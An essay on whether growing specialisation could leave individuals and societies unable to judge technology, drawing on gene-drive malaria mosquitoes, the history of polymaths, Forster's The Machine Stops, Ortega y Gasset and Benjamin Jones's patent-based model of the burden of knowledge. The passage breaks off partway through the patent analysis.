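# The "threshold of incomprehensibility": whether specialisation can make it impossible to judge technology collectively

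## The claim and the argument for it

The threshold of incomprehensibility is a supposed point in the growth of technology after which no person understands enough to judge what to do with it, so society also loses the ability to judge. The supposed cause is specialisation, in which each person's knowledge narrows as total knowledge grows. Able people who each know one field very well would be enough to bring this about, without any superhuman machine.

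"Singularity" usually means the moment when technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means to create such minds within thirty years. Writers who use the word this way tend to expect an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines in a runaway cycle, or an event horizon, past which nobody today can predict events.

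The phrase "threshold of incomprehensibility" is a descriptive label with no known author, but similar ideas have appeared before. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* includes a definition, "alleged" to be the mathematician John von Neumann's, in which progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". The programmer Ian Lance Taylor, in *Singularity, Schmingularity*, doubted that any machine singularity was likely. He added in a follow-up that if "singularity" means the point beyond which life becomes unpredictable and perhaps incomprehensible, it happened early in the 20th century.

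### A decision that needs several sciences

African governments may soon have to decide whether to release gene-drive mosquitoes to fight malaria. There were an estimated 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, about 95% of them in Africa, according to Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads Africa needs data on gene edited mosquitos*. Mosquitoes are also becoming resistant to the insecticides that used to limit the disease.

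A gene drive is a piece of engineered DNA that spreads through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring. *Systematic identification of plausible pathways to potential harm via problem formulation* (Connolly, Mumford and colleagues, 2021) assesses a design for West Africa in which the inserted DNA codes for a cutting enzyme and for a guide that leads the enzyme to one spot in the mosquito's genome. When a mosquito inherits the drive on one chromosome, the enzyme cuts the matching chromosome at the same spot, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across. Well over half of the mosquito's offspring then carry the drive. Females with one copy stay fertile and keep spreading it, but females with two copies are sterile, so the population shrinks as they become common. *Who decides whether to use gene drives against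 malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* (Science News) reports that a drive of this general kind wiped out captive populations in eight to twelve generations in a small laboratory study. Nobody has yet released one in Africa.

A geneticist can explain the copying and measure how fast the drive spreads through caged mosquitoes. These results don't show whether malaria will fall, because several mosquito species transmit it in Africa and much of the work has gone into one of them, *Anopheles gambiae*. An entomologist knows which species bite people in a given district, but needs an epidemiologist to estimate how many malaria cases those bites will cause. In *Considerations for Postrelease Environmental Safety Monitoring of Gene Drive-Modified Mosquitoes*, Abram, Bouyer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of success: genetic (the drive spreads and stays stable), entomological (the target species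 becomes worse at transmitting malaria) and epidemiological (fewer people catch it). A drive could succeed genetically but reduce malaria cases less than hoped.

An environmental scientist interviewed by Githuku in *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* pointed out that mosquito larvae break down organic matter in wetlands, and that predators of mosquitoes might decline or change their diet. An ecologist can trace these effects, but ecology has no unit for weighing a thinner wetland food web against a child's life. A lawyer can tell a government that gene-drive organisms fall under the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on living modified organisms whose parties must assess the risks before release. But the lawyer cannot tell whether the resulting assessment is any good. The people who would live among the mosquitoes have to consent on the basis of explanations that may be inadequate. A human rights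 activist in Kampala told Githuku, "You cannot simplify this technology enough to guarantee full understanding."

Specialists cannot easily divide the question among themselves and have somebody add up their answers, as the risk analysis by Connolly and colleagues illustrates. They identified 46 causal pathways that could lead to eight potential harms, covering biodiversity, water quality, and human and animal health. In 35 of the 46, the size of the risk depends directly on how well the gene drive suppresses the mosquitoes, but stronger suppression raises some risks and lowers others. It leaves fewer modified mosquitoes to harm the animals that eat them, but it also empties the mosquito's niche, which makes it more likely that a competitor will move in and crowd out a species people value. The ecologist therefore needs the population geneticist's estimate of suppression to finish estimating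 these risks. Combining findings from several fields into one judgement about what to do is called integration, and it falls outside the work of all these specialists.

Knowledge is divided, and some of the evidence does not exist yet. Lanzaro and Kormos, who write as developers of the technology, argue in *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?* (2025) that only confined field trials can supply it. They blame the delay on groups that confuse a small trial with full deployment. Other evidence may always be hard to get. Abram and colleagues cite a European Food Safety Authority review, which concluded that open-ended monitoring for surprises is unlikely to work for gene-drive insects because it would be extremely difficult to detect an ecological change, decide whether it is harmful and trace it to the mosquitoes.

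Politics also affects collective decisions about technology. In August 2025 the research consortium Target Malaria released 16,000 modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso. The mosquitoes carried no gene drive, and the project had its biosafety, environmental and community approvals. The authorities still stopped it, and the work was over within about a week. Githuku attributes the public opposition partly to disinformation, including claims that the mosquitoes were meant to sterilise people. A polymath in charge of the whole decision would face the same missing data and the same rumours. The argument for a threshold of incomprehensibility concerns whatever difficulty remains because no one person knows everything that people collectively know.

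### The argument in six steps

Stated as premises and conclusions, the argument runs as follows.

1. The stock of knowledge relevant to decisions about technology grows.
2. What one person can learn in a lifetime is bounded.
3. Judging a course of action requires understanding across the fields it touches.
4. So a time comes when no person can judge the course of action.
5. A group cannot judge what none of its members can judge.
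6. So, from that time on, collective judgement fails.

The first two premises are plausible, but they do not establish the conclusion about individuals on their own. Nobody can judge a decision that requires more knowledge than one person can learn. However, growth in total knowledge does not guarantee that any decision will require that much. Most new knowledge has no bearing on a decision about mosquitoes, and some of it makes the decision easier, since a good trial result can replace a lot of conjecture. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, that the knowledge required for important decisions grows along with total knowledge and eventually exceeds what one person can learn.

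That assumption has some support. A health ministry needs to understand the genetics of inheritance to release a gene drive, but not to hand out bed nets. However, *R* may have been high all along. In their comparison with older methods of pest control, Abram and colleagues point out that regulators recommend monitoring the effects of broad-spectrum insecticides on other organisms but generally do not require it. The same is true of classical biological control, the release of predators or parasites against a pest, even though those animals can persist indefinitely and cross borders. If nobody integrated the relevant sciences before those decisions either, then what has grown is partly the awareness of how much a good decision requires, and the present would be less of a break with the past than the argument suggests.

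The third premise is weak because "understanding" is ambiguous. If it means what a working specialist has, the premise implies that almost nobody has ever judged anything. But it could mean only enough grasp to follow the specialists' conclusions and see how they bear on one another. That requires much less, and *R* may stay within a lifetime's reach for a long time.

The first four steps are about individuals, and only the fifth premise extends the argument to society. That premise looks false, because engineers build working airliners that none of them could build alone. A defender can reasonably reply that airliners are tested, so engineers who misunderstand one another find out when the parts do not fit. A decision to release a self-spreading gene has no comparable test beforehand. For a group to judge it, somebody therefore has to check by reasoning that the separate findings fit together,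 and that person has to understand all of them.

The gene-drive case offers a little evidence against this. *Anopheles* experts and others met at a workshop in Reston, Virginia, in 2016 to work out how gene-drive mosquitoes might do harm, and participants at four African consultations then did the same between 2016 and 2018. According to *Problem formulation for gene drive mosquitoes designed to reduce malaria transmission*, the African groups identified very similar pathways to harm. One would not expect different groups pooling partial knowledge to produce such similar lists if groups only collect reports. But they used the same method, so they could have missed the same harms, and listing possible harms is much easier than weighing them.

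### Using, explaining, predicting and judging

Much of the argument's appeal comes from conflating four things a person can do with a technology. Using it means getting the intended result, as a field worker does by opening the right cage in the right village. Explaining it means knowing how it works, in this case how the enzyme cuts DNA and the cell repairs it. Predicting its effects means knowing what will happen once it is in use, such as how far the mosquitoes will travel and what will fill their niche. Judging whether to adopt it means comparing its predicted effects with those of the alternatives, including doing nothing, and deciding which outcome is better.

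In practice, people can have one of these abilities without another. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone could explain fermentation. A molecular biologist may be able to explain fully how a gene drive works without being able to predict what it will do to a wetland. Judging also requires standards that explanation and prediction can't supply. Abram and colleagues note that nobody can determine whether a release has caused harm without prior agreement on what counts as harm and how much is unacceptable, and that this agreement is partly about values.

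The familiar evidence for incomprehension mostly shows that people can't explain how technologies work. Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* gives the example of the iPod, which looks simple but uses technology that only a tiny percentage of its users understand. That is true, but we can infer little from it about whether those users, or their governments, could judge the merits of portable music players.

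The usual reassuring evidence, on the other hand, is mostly about using technology. Taylor describes buying a plastic swimming pool for a child. Making and selling it involved oil extraction, a factory probably in China, a chain of shippers and middlemen, and an electronic cash register, each with its own specialists. He writes that a modern Leonardo could learn all of that, but would then have to start on the clothing aisle. He thinks this does not matter, because people have developed abstractions, simplified interfaces such as the shop itself, which hide what the customer does not need to know. He allows that modern financial markets may be an exception.

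This seems right about shopping, but customers in a shop learn enough to buy a pool, and very little of what they would need to decide how much plastic a country should produce. An abstraction made for users may leave out the side effects that people judging a technology would want to know about. A good risk assessment is an attempt to make an abstraction for those people, which is harder because its author has to know in advance which details will matter.

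### Three claims of different strength

The weak claim is that nobody knows everything. Hardly anyone disputes it, and Project Syndicate treats the disappearance of the Renaissance man as common knowledge. The middle claim, which is the fourth step of the argument, is that no individual can judge the large decisions about technology. The strong claim is that no group can judge them either. Only the strong claim would make the threshold a turning point for society, but it has the least direct evidence. Examples like the iPod and the swimming pool support only the weak claim.

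Groups still make decisions about technology, and the strong claim does not predict that they will stop. In October 2025 the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, who include governments, non-governmental organisations and Indigenous peoples' organisations, adopted what IUCN (2025) called the first global policy on synthetic biology and nature conservation. According to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*, delegates first rejected a moratorium by a single vote and then approved case-by-case evaluation with 88% in favour.

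A believer in the strong claim can accept all of this. Assemblies can still vote and reach decisions, but a coin toss would also have settled the question of the moratorium. The strong claim is that the result no longer depends on the merits of the options, so a worse technology would not necessarily have fared worse in the vote. The vote count cannot establish whether this is true. The policy that passed also leaves the difficult judgments for later, because each case will need its own evaluation by people with the same divided knowledge.

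### Forster's Machine

E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) is an early picture of a society in this condition. Its people live underground in separate rooms while a worldwide Machine feeds, houses and entertains them. The better each attendant knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, and in all the world there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole".

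The first faults are small. Vashti, a lecturer, complains of odd sighs in her music to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. When she threatens to complain to the Central Committee, she learns that it receives complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. The sighs continue, and she comes to hear them as part of the melody. Then beds stop arriving all over the world, and the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Late in the crisis, somebody asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station, which is in France. Soon afterwards the whole communication system fails without warning, and the civilisation ends.

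Forster saw that people can keep using a technology long after they have lost the ability to explain it. His characters press the right buttons almost to the end, but they learn nothing from this skill about the state of the Machine. The committees are also a fair caricature of a group with no integrator, where every part does its job by passing the question on.

However, the story fits the first premise poorly, because knowledge of the Machine has not outgrown the human mind. "Master brains" once understood all of it and left full directions. Their successors each mastered a portion of these, and nobody bothered to recombine the portions. People had come to worship the Machine and pray to its handbook, and a celebrated lecturer was telling them to beware of first-hand ideas. On Forster's account, a society can lose the ability to judge its technology through comfort and reverence, without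 any growth in knowledge.

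## Whether anyone ever knew everything, and how the generalist disappeared

The argument for a threshold only works if at least one person could once judge technology. In Forster's story, "master brains" once understood the whole Machine. The Renaissance man of popular history is a similar figure, a generalist with a working knowledge of most fields. If nobody ever had such knowledge, societies have always made decisions without it, so its absence cannot be what makes them fail today.

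### The last man who knew everything

Four recent biographies, each of a different man, are titled *The Last Man Who Knew Everything*. The cultural historian Peter Burke lists their subjects in *The polymath in the age of specialisation*, published in Engelsberg Ideas: Athanasius Kircher, a German Jesuit who died in 1680; Thomas Young, an English physician and physicist active around 1800; Joseph Leidy, an American anatomist of the mid-19th century; and Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who died in 1954.

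Biographers can place the threshold anywhere in a span of 274 years, which is too wide a range to mark a clear threshold. Each has picked someone who was broad compared with the people who came after him, and they don't seem to be disputing a date. As long as specialisation continues there will always be such a person, and a writer in 2100 may well give the title to somebody alive now. The title is therefore evidence of a gradual trend.

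Burke dismisses the search for the last person who knew everything as myth-making, according to Prospect's *The polymath myth* (2020). He defines a polymath more modestly, as someone who has contributed to several academic fields. Even the biographers don't take their title literally. In his life of Young, *The Last Man Who Knew Everything*, Andrew Robinson suggests that no single writer could cover all of Young's work.

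The Renaissance ideal was also more modest than the legend. A reviewer for S-USIH, the Society for U.S. Intellectual History, quotes the 15th-century printer William Caxton on the "universal man in almost all sciences", rather than in all of them. A courtier had to speak several languages, play an instrument and write verse, a demanding education that still left out most of what people knew. Burke's book *The Polymath* (2020) covers 500 Western polymaths from about 1400 onwards. Hoyte-West (2022) reports in *Book review of The Polymath* that Burke found only a few of the celebrated all-rounders of 1400 to 1600 met his definition.

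### What Leonardo, Kircher, Leibniz and Young knew

Leonardo da Vinci (1452–1519) trained in a painter's workshop and never went to university. He knew a great deal about painting, machines and the bodies he dissected, but he knew little Latin, the language of most scholarly books, so much of the learning of his day was closed to him. He also left so many projects unfinished that Burke calls the habit of dropping one project for a more enticing one "Leonardo syndrome".

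Kircher had the books that Leonardo lacked. He worked in Rome, where Jesuit missionaries sent him reports of plants, animals and customs from around the world. He wrote more than 40 works on subjects including China, magnetism, music, fossils and mining. The Vatican Observatory describes his scientific contributions as "largely hit-or-miss". He falsely claimed to have deciphered Egyptian hieroglyphs and squared the circle. Descartes thought him a charlatan, but no one alive could read hieroglyphs, so no one could show exactly where his translations went wrong. A generalist who knows more subjects than any of his readers is hard to check, so a society that relied on one would have to take his judgement on trust.

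Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) has a better claim to having known everything. He developed calculus independently of Newton and contributed to philosophy, history, law, theology and the study of languages. His manuscripts show that he was also keenly interested in astronomy, botany, geology and medicine, though that doesn't mean he mastered them. He earned part of his living as a librarian, and complained of the "horrible heap of books" that kept growing.

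Young (1773–1829) may be the most impressive of the four, because so much of his work has lasted. He showed that light behaves as a wave, explained how the eye focuses and proposed that it detects three basic colours. But in the lectures he published in 1807, he denied any immediate connection between electricity and magnetism, and Hans Christian Ørsted found one in 1820. Young could not have avoided this mistake by reading more, because the knowledge did not exist yet.

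Young's work on Egyptian writing shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of breadth. Between 1814 and 1819 he worked out that some hieroglyphs represent sounds, but then other subjects distracted him. Jean-François Champollion, who cared about little except Egypt, finished the decipherment. In 1827 the Italian scholar Amedeo Peyron wrote to Young of the "universal regret" that he kept moving from one science to another, and added that Young's books contained mistakes he could have corrected himself. Robinson thinks the hieroglyphs needed both a polymath and a specialist. He contrasts them with Linear B, an early Greek script that Michael Ventris, an architect without a degree in classics, deciphered in 1952 after better-trained classicists had failed. Ventris also relied on work by specialists. In both cases breadth helped someone notice a connection, which requires knowing far less than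 everything.

### Too much to read

Scholars complained of having too much to read long before modern technology. In *Too Much to Know* (2010), the historian Ann Blair finds such complaints in antiquity, in the Middle Ages and outside the West. In 1621 the Oxford scholar Robert Burton wrote of books that "our eyes ache with reading, our fingers with turning". Descartes argued that even if books contained all knowledge, reading them would take longer than a lifetime, and finding the useful parts would be harder than discovering them afresh. He preferred to start again from first principles. If he was right about the reading, nobody could master the written record even in the 17th century, which looks to Burke like a golden age of polymaths.

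Most scholars kept the books and built tools for handling them. Blair describes four operations: storing, sorting, selecting and summarising. Compilers copied out excerpts, arranged them under headings and added alphabetical indexes, which Blair traces to the 13th century. These compilations grew from the 430,000 words of Domenico Nani Mirabelli's *Polyanthea* (1503) to the 10 million of Laurentius Beyerlinck's eight-volume *Magnum theatrum humanae vitae* (1631). Reading Beyerlinck's work at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would have taken about twelve weeks, but such books were designed so that readers could look things up without reading the whole text.

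These tools made knowledge easier to find but did much less to help people judge it. According to Blair, compilers took responsibility for accurately reporting what others had written, but not for whether it was true, and they told readers to use their own judgement in choosing from it. With an index, a physician could find within minutes what ten authorities had written about a remedy, but he still had to decide which to believe and what to do for the patient. The gene-drive committees discussed in the previous section have the same difficulty, despite much better search tools.

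By the middle of the 18th century, a book meant to cover everything needed a team. Denis Diderot edited the French *Encyclopédie* and wrote several hundred of its articles, on subjects from acoustics to the crafts, but he had nearly 140 contributors.

Historians disagree about why there was so much more to know. The ancient Greek physician Dioscorides described about 500 plants, Caspar Bauhin listed 6,000 in 1623, and John Ray had 18,000 by 1682. Burke attributes this growth to European expansion into other continents. Blair, following the historian Brian Ogilvie, thinks the increase up to Bauhin came mostly from naturalists looking harder at plants in Europe and in places they had long known, such as the Levant, rather than from New World plants. She calls the underlying attitude "info-lust". If she is right, the stock of knowledge grew partly because people came to think more was worth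 recording. A person then falls further behind what there is to know without knowing any less than before, as with the monitoring of gene drives.

### Three crises and several kinds of generalist

Burke divides the history into three crises of knowledge, using "crisis" in its old medical sense of the turning point at which a patient dies or recovers. The first came in the 17th century, after printing had multiplied books. The second came in the 19th, when steam presses and cheap paper multiplied journals and newspapers. The third is the digital crisis now under way. Each time, people complained that there was too much to know, and more specialisation followed.

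This pattern is hard to reconcile with a single threshold. People in 1650 had much the same evidence of being overwhelmed as people have today, yet scholars reorganised their work and carried on. A believer in the threshold can fairly answer that the third crisis is faster than the others, as Burke agrees, and that two recoveries do not guarantee another. But the threshold is then a prediction about the future, with no past example of anyone crossing it.

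Generalists also changed as knowledge grew. The 18th-century man of letters, such as the Spanish monk Benito Jerónimo Feijóo, followed discoveries in many fields and wrote about them readably, but made no serious discoveries of his own. The Critic describes two later types from Burke's book. A "clustered" polymath contributes to several neighbouring fields, while a "passive" one studies many fields without contributing to them. The magazine's reviewer suspects that the first gives up the "poly" (many) and the second the "math" (learning). "Serial" polymaths move from one discipline to the next and take their habits of thought with them. Vilfredo Pareto, for example, began as a railway engineer and carried the idea of equilibrium into economics and then sociology.

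The passive polymath is the kind that matters for judging technology. A minister deciding about gene drives needs to follow the geneticist and the ecologist, but doesn't need to publish in either field. Burke's definition, which requires original contributions, is therefore too strict for this purpose, and the decline of people who meet it is little evidence of how many can follow arguments in six sciences.

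Counting polymaths doesn't settle whether generalists have disappeared either. Robinson notes that about half of Burke's 500 polymaths lived after Young, but Burke admits that his selection is arbitrary. The later names include the novelist Vladimir Nabokov, who qualifies for his research on butterflies. The number of working scholars has also grown so much since Young's death in 1829 that an equal number of polymaths would be a much smaller share of them.

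### Specialisation becomes a career

In the 19th century specialisation acquired a vocabulary and then paid university posts. The English word "scientist" dates from 1834 and the French *spécialiste* from 1848. The philosopher Auguste Comte coined *spécialisation*, and John Stuart Mill brought it into English. Burke points out that both men were polymaths. Universities in Germany, the United States and elsewhere set up new institutes, departments and courses. By Burke's account, Cambridge undergraduates before 1870 had to choose between classics and mathematics, and Charles Darwin picked up his botany and geology informally. Courses in law and modern history followed soon after 1870, and English literature in 1917.

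Once a subject has a department, it can employ people for life. Its professors examine students, hire the best and judge their work by what they publish in the subject's journals. A young chemist who spends two years on theology has nothing to show the people who decide on promotions. By the end of the century, laboratories also had teams, and contemporaries compared this "big science" to mass production in factories.

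Breadth could damage a reputation even before this. Young published some of his work anonymously because he feared patients would not trust a doctor with so many other interests. Robinson, in *Professors, Polymaths and Progress*, imagines Darwin having to write a doctorate on barnacles and join a life sciences department instead of sailing round the world on the *Beagle*. Institutions could be flexible well into the 20th century. When Michael Polanyi, professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, wanted to concentrate on philosophy, the university let him keep his chair and moved him across the campus. An audience there laughed loudly when Burke recently asked what would happen to a professor who requested this today.

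This history complicates the argument's second premise, that one person can learn only so much in a lifetime. That limit did not change between Polanyi's transfer and the laughter, so part of the generalist's decline comes from rules about hiring and promotion, which people could change and some have tried to. The universities of Sussex and Bielefeld were founded on interdisciplinary lines in the 1960s, and in a passage quoted in The Nation Thailand's *The Polymath*, Burke describes the late 20th century as an age of "institutionalized anti-specialization". But he also sees the departments of the 19th century as dykes against a flood of information, and removing them would not reduce the amount of information. Working out how much of the narrowing comes from the amount there is to learn requires data such as the economist Benjamin Jones's statistics on inventors.

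### Ortega's "learned ignoramus"

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought that specialisation had already damaged society's judgement. In "The Barbarism of 'Specialisation'", a chapter of *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), he began by claiming that science itself is not specialised. Newton's generation had to unify physics to found it, but further progress required each scientist to work on a narrower area. Ortega traced this narrowing over three generations. At the start of the 19th century, some men still had encyclopaedic learning. By 1890, the typical scientist knew only a small corner of one science and regarded curiosity about the rest as dilettantism.

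Ortega argued that such people can still make discoveries, because scientific methods are reliable enough to apply almost mechanically, without a firm grasp of what they mean. These discoveries make the specialist confident. Ortega called him a "learned ignoramus", who knows nothing about politics and art but approaches them with an expert's self-assurance and refuses to listen to anyone who knows better. He concluded that there were more scientists than ever but far fewer cultured people than around 1750. He also thought science would suffer, because someone needs to unify it from time to time, and this becomes harder as it grows.

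In the threshold argument, people fail to judge technology because they don't know enough, whereas Ortega's specialists fail because they don't realise they don't know enough, a fault that more humility would partly correct.

His evidence is thin. He wrote that anyone could observe how foolishly scientists behave outside their field, but he did not compare them with anyone else. The best reason to doubt him is that overconfidence is much older than specialisation and affects generalists at least as badly. Kircher knew as many subjects as anybody in Europe, but he announced solutions to problems he had not solved. A specialist at least has one field in which colleagues will correct him, and he may learn from them what a real proof looks like.

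Ortega's forecast has also held up badly. He believed that specialised science would soon be unable to advance without a new synthesis, and that only a new and more systematic "Encyclopedia" could save physics. Physicists have since explained the nucleus, invented the transistor and found the Higgs boson, with far more specialisation than he knew and no such encyclopaedia. The National Interest's *Ortega and the Myth of the Mass* similarly objects that readers give him undeserved credit for political foresight. A defender could rightly say that progress in physics does not prove wisdom about its uses, but that leaves open whether the cultured people of 1750 were any wiser.

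### Whether generalists judged technology any better

A well-read scholar in 1500 could perhaps know most of what educated Europeans considered worth reading, but that reading was not enough to understand the technology of the time. Farmers, smiths and shipwrights knew a great deal that few of them wrote down. Blair distinguishes such skill, which people passed on by speech and practice in homes, markets and workshops, from the textual information she studies. Diderot and his colleagues had to go into workshops and question artisans because books did not explain how the artisans worked.

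Leibniz was among the most broadly educated people in Europe, but local specialists judged better than he did whether windmills could drain the silver mines in the Harz mountains. He began trying in 1679, with windmills of his own design. The mining officials, who knew the site, doubted that it would work. The duke stopped the project in 1685, after years of trouble and expense.

Wide reading also gave people little power to foresee consequences. The French librarian Adrien Baillet, who knew more than most about books, feared that printing would produce so many of them that barbarism would return. He was wrong, and people were already building the indexes and reference works that made the growing number of books manageable. Young was more cautious. He wrote that it is "impossible to foresee the capabilities of improvement in any science", and thought it best for mankind that some researchers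 should work narrowly while others ranged widely.

Young's work on life insurance is a fair test of what a generalist could contribute. The Equitable Society calculated its terms for the whole country from deaths recorded in Northamptonshire between 1735 and 1780. Young knew from his medical work that death rates varied widely, from about one person in 36 each year in Middlesex, which included London, to one in 73 in rural Wales. He was right to object, and seeing why required medicine, geography and mathematics together. But his own formula had some twenty constants and was too complicated to use for calculating annuities, and the industry ignored it.

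Young sat on committees on other technical questions, such as the dangers of gas lighting in London. Even with a man like him available, governments did not leave the decision to him alone. Similarly, Fermi was one of four physicists who advised the American government in June 1945 on the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. They saw no acceptable alternative to military use, but added that they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

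## What the data show about growing specialisation

Rules about hiring and promotion explain part of the generalist's decline, but specialisation might have grown without them. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that each discovery adds to what the next generation must learn before making its own. Responding to Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, he writes that "one must first climb up their backs". He calls this growing amount of required learning the burden of knowledge.

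When there is more to learn, people can study for longer or learn a narrower subject, and those who learn a narrower subject need colleagues. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor, which was Ted Hoff's idea. Hoff developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and according to the history Jones quotes, he was probably the only person in the world who could.

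### The circle of knowledge

Jones's model divides technology into areas of application, such as aircraft or drugs. Each area draws on several kinds of basic knowledge, which for aircraft include fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. Jones represents these kinds of knowledge as points on a circle with a circumference of 1. The circle also has a depth, *D*, which is how much a person must learn at any point to reach the frontier of knowledge.

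At the start of a career, a person becomes either a production worker, who needs no education, or an inventor. An inventor chooses an area, a place on its circle and a breadth, *b*, which is the share of the circle to learn. Someone with a breadth of 0.25 learns a quarter of the circle, all the way to the frontier. The amount learned is *b* × *D*, and the cost of education is that amount raised to a power:

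$$E = (b \times D)^{\varepsilon}$$

Breadth is worth acquiring because people who know more can combine more things. Jones assumes that an inventor has ideas at a rate proportional to breadth raised to another power, β, which is smaller than ε. Inventors have fewer new ideas when many others have chosen the same specialty, because they duplicate one another's work. Turning an idea into a product takes knowledge from the whole circle, so the smallest possible team is 1/*b*, rounded up.

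Each inventor picks the breadth of knowledge that leaves the most income after paying for education. At that breadth, learning slightly more would add as much to costs as to income. A 1% increase in breadth raises income by about β% and costs by about ε%, so the two increases are equal only if education costs β/ε of income. This fraction is the same however deep the field is.

Finally, depth in Jones's model grows with the economy, in proportion to productivity raised to the power δ. The table uses hypothetical numbers, with β = 1 and ε = 2, so that education takes half of an inventor's income.

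| | Depth | Breadth | Amount learned | Cost of education | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow field | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Deep field, same year | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Shallow field after productivity and depth double | 2 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 3 |

Inventors in the deep field learn as much as those in the shallow one, but what they learn covers half as much of their circle. In the last row, productivity has doubled, so incomes and spending on education have doubled too. Because the cost rises with the square of the amount learned, twice the spending buys only 1.41 times the learning. Depth has also doubled, so breadth falls from 0.5 to 0.35 and the team needs a third member.

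Breadth falls only when δ is greater than 1/ε, that is, when the frontier recedes faster than people increase their learning. If depth had grown only 1.41 times, education would have kept pace and inventors would still cover half the circle. The model therefore doesn't prove that growing knowledge had to eliminate generalists, and whether it did has to be checked against data.

When inventors' expertise narrows, each has fewer ideas, and the economy needs more and more inventors to keep growing at the same rate. This fits the 20th century, when the number of researchers rose enormously and productivity growth did not speed up. But the data would look much the same if researchers had found the easiest ideas first, and Jones notes that the two effects play similar roles in his equation for growth.

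### Copernicus and the laptop

New theories can make old learning unnecessary, which the assumption that depth rises with productivity ignores. By the 15th century, improving on Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy meant mastering an elaborate system of epicycles, extra circles that made the planets' predicted paths fit the observations. Once astronomers had put the Sun at the centre and replaced circles with ellipses, students could skip nearly all of this. Chemists likewise do not have to learn alchemy. Jones accepts that a scientific revolution could lower the burden by simplifying what people have to learn.

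New theories can take a long time to reduce what people must learn. Copernicus kept epicycles in his own system, and Kepler needed Tycho Brahe's decades of observations to eliminate them. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before relativity, so relativity added to the syllabus. New theories also do little to shorten the lists of particular facts that many decisions about technology depend on. An official who needs to know which mosquitoes bite people in a given district will still have to find out, even if genetic theory becomes simpler.

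Another objection is that people can use tools without knowing everything that went into making them. A software entrepreneur depends on decades of work on chips and networks but can buy nearly all of it in a laptop. Biologists use electron microscopes that they could not build. Jones's assumption that somebody on the team must know each part of the circle of knowledge is too strict if the team can buy tools that replace some of that knowledge.

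This is a good reason to doubt that specialisation slows invention down very much, but buying a microscope does not teach a biologist optics.

### Patents and birthdays

Jones tested his theory on 2.9 million patents that the United States issued between 1963 and 1999. The 2.1 million issued from 1975 on list their inventors, so he could follow people from one patent to the next. Because patents do not include ages, he looked up inventors' names and postcodes on AnyBirthday.com, a website compiled from public records, and found birth dates for 56,281 of them.

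The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, with increases in all 36 technological categories that Jones examined. It has kept rising, and *The Team-Based Reality of Modern Innovation* (Crouch, 2024) reports an average of 3.2 in 2024. *Continued growth in the number of inventors per patent* (Crouch, 2021) found that the median application also lists at least three inventors, so a few enormous teams do not explain the rise. The list of inventors is only a rough guide to how many people's knowledge an invention needed, because it leaves out those who made the inventors' tools, such as microscopes, and companies may have changed whom they name.

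*Extensive growth of inventions*, an analysis of nearly 7 million patents from 1976 to 2018, found that the number of patents per inventor has fallen continuously, including in biotechnology and artificial intelligence. Jones would expect this, but part of the fall may reflect larger teams rather than less productive inventors. If teams double in size and each inventor still appears on as many patents as before, the number of patents per inventor halves.

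To estimate how long people spend learning, Jones used the age at which they first appear on a patent. He counted only those who first appeared in 1985 or later and were between 25 and 35 at the time, because older people might have had patents from before his records began. Among these 6,541 inventors, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.

Age is the weakest of Jones's measures. He had birth dates for only 7.5% of American inventors, and they were not a random sample. He needed a postcode to find a birth date, and patents almost never gave one unless the inventor still owned the rights, so his sample consists of people who had worked independently at least once. The age limits also restrict how far the average age at first patent can move, since anyone whose first patent comes at 36 is excluded. Jones found similar trends with other age limits, but no upward trend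 among people who started at 35 or later.

Other evidence on training is mixed. The age at which future Nobel prizewinners took their highest degree rose by about four years per century. American doctorates also took longer, but only until the 1990s. The median time from starting graduate school to finishing a science or engineering doctorate was 6.4 years in 1974, 7.7 in 1994 and 6.8 in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*.

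These figures leave out postdoctoral posts, which had become more common in the life sciences by the time Jones wrote. But the length of a doctorate clearly depends on many things besides how much there is to learn. In education, the median rose from 9.9 years in 1974 to 15.9 in 1994, then fell to 12.3 in 2024. Changes in the amount there was to learn are unlikely to explain both the rise and the fall.

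Jones measured specialisation by checking whether each solo inventor's next patent fell into a different one of the Patent Office's 414 classes. The probability of switching fell by about 6% per decade. He left out teams because specialists in a team can change fields easily if their colleagues supply the missing knowledge. This was sensible, but it means that the measure covers a shrinking group, since single-inventor applications have become rarer.

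Between 1985 and 1993, lone inventors still moved to a different class 52% of the time. Even when Jones used only six very broad categories, they switched 29% of the time on average. Inventors who changed fields this often were hardly confined to one specialty, although Jones's main estimates cover only those who applied for their next patent within three years.

### Why inventors start at the same age in every field

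Jones also compared fields. For each patent, he counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on back. He used the size of this citation tree to measure how much knowledge lay behind the invention. Patents with bigger trees tended to have bigger teams, and lone inventors who held them were less likely to switch fields. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for patents on amusement devices.

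People in deeper fields did not start inventing much later, even though they have more to learn. The average age at first invention was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, including furniture, organic chemistry and nuclear technology. An unusually large citation tree raised that average by at most a tenth of a year.

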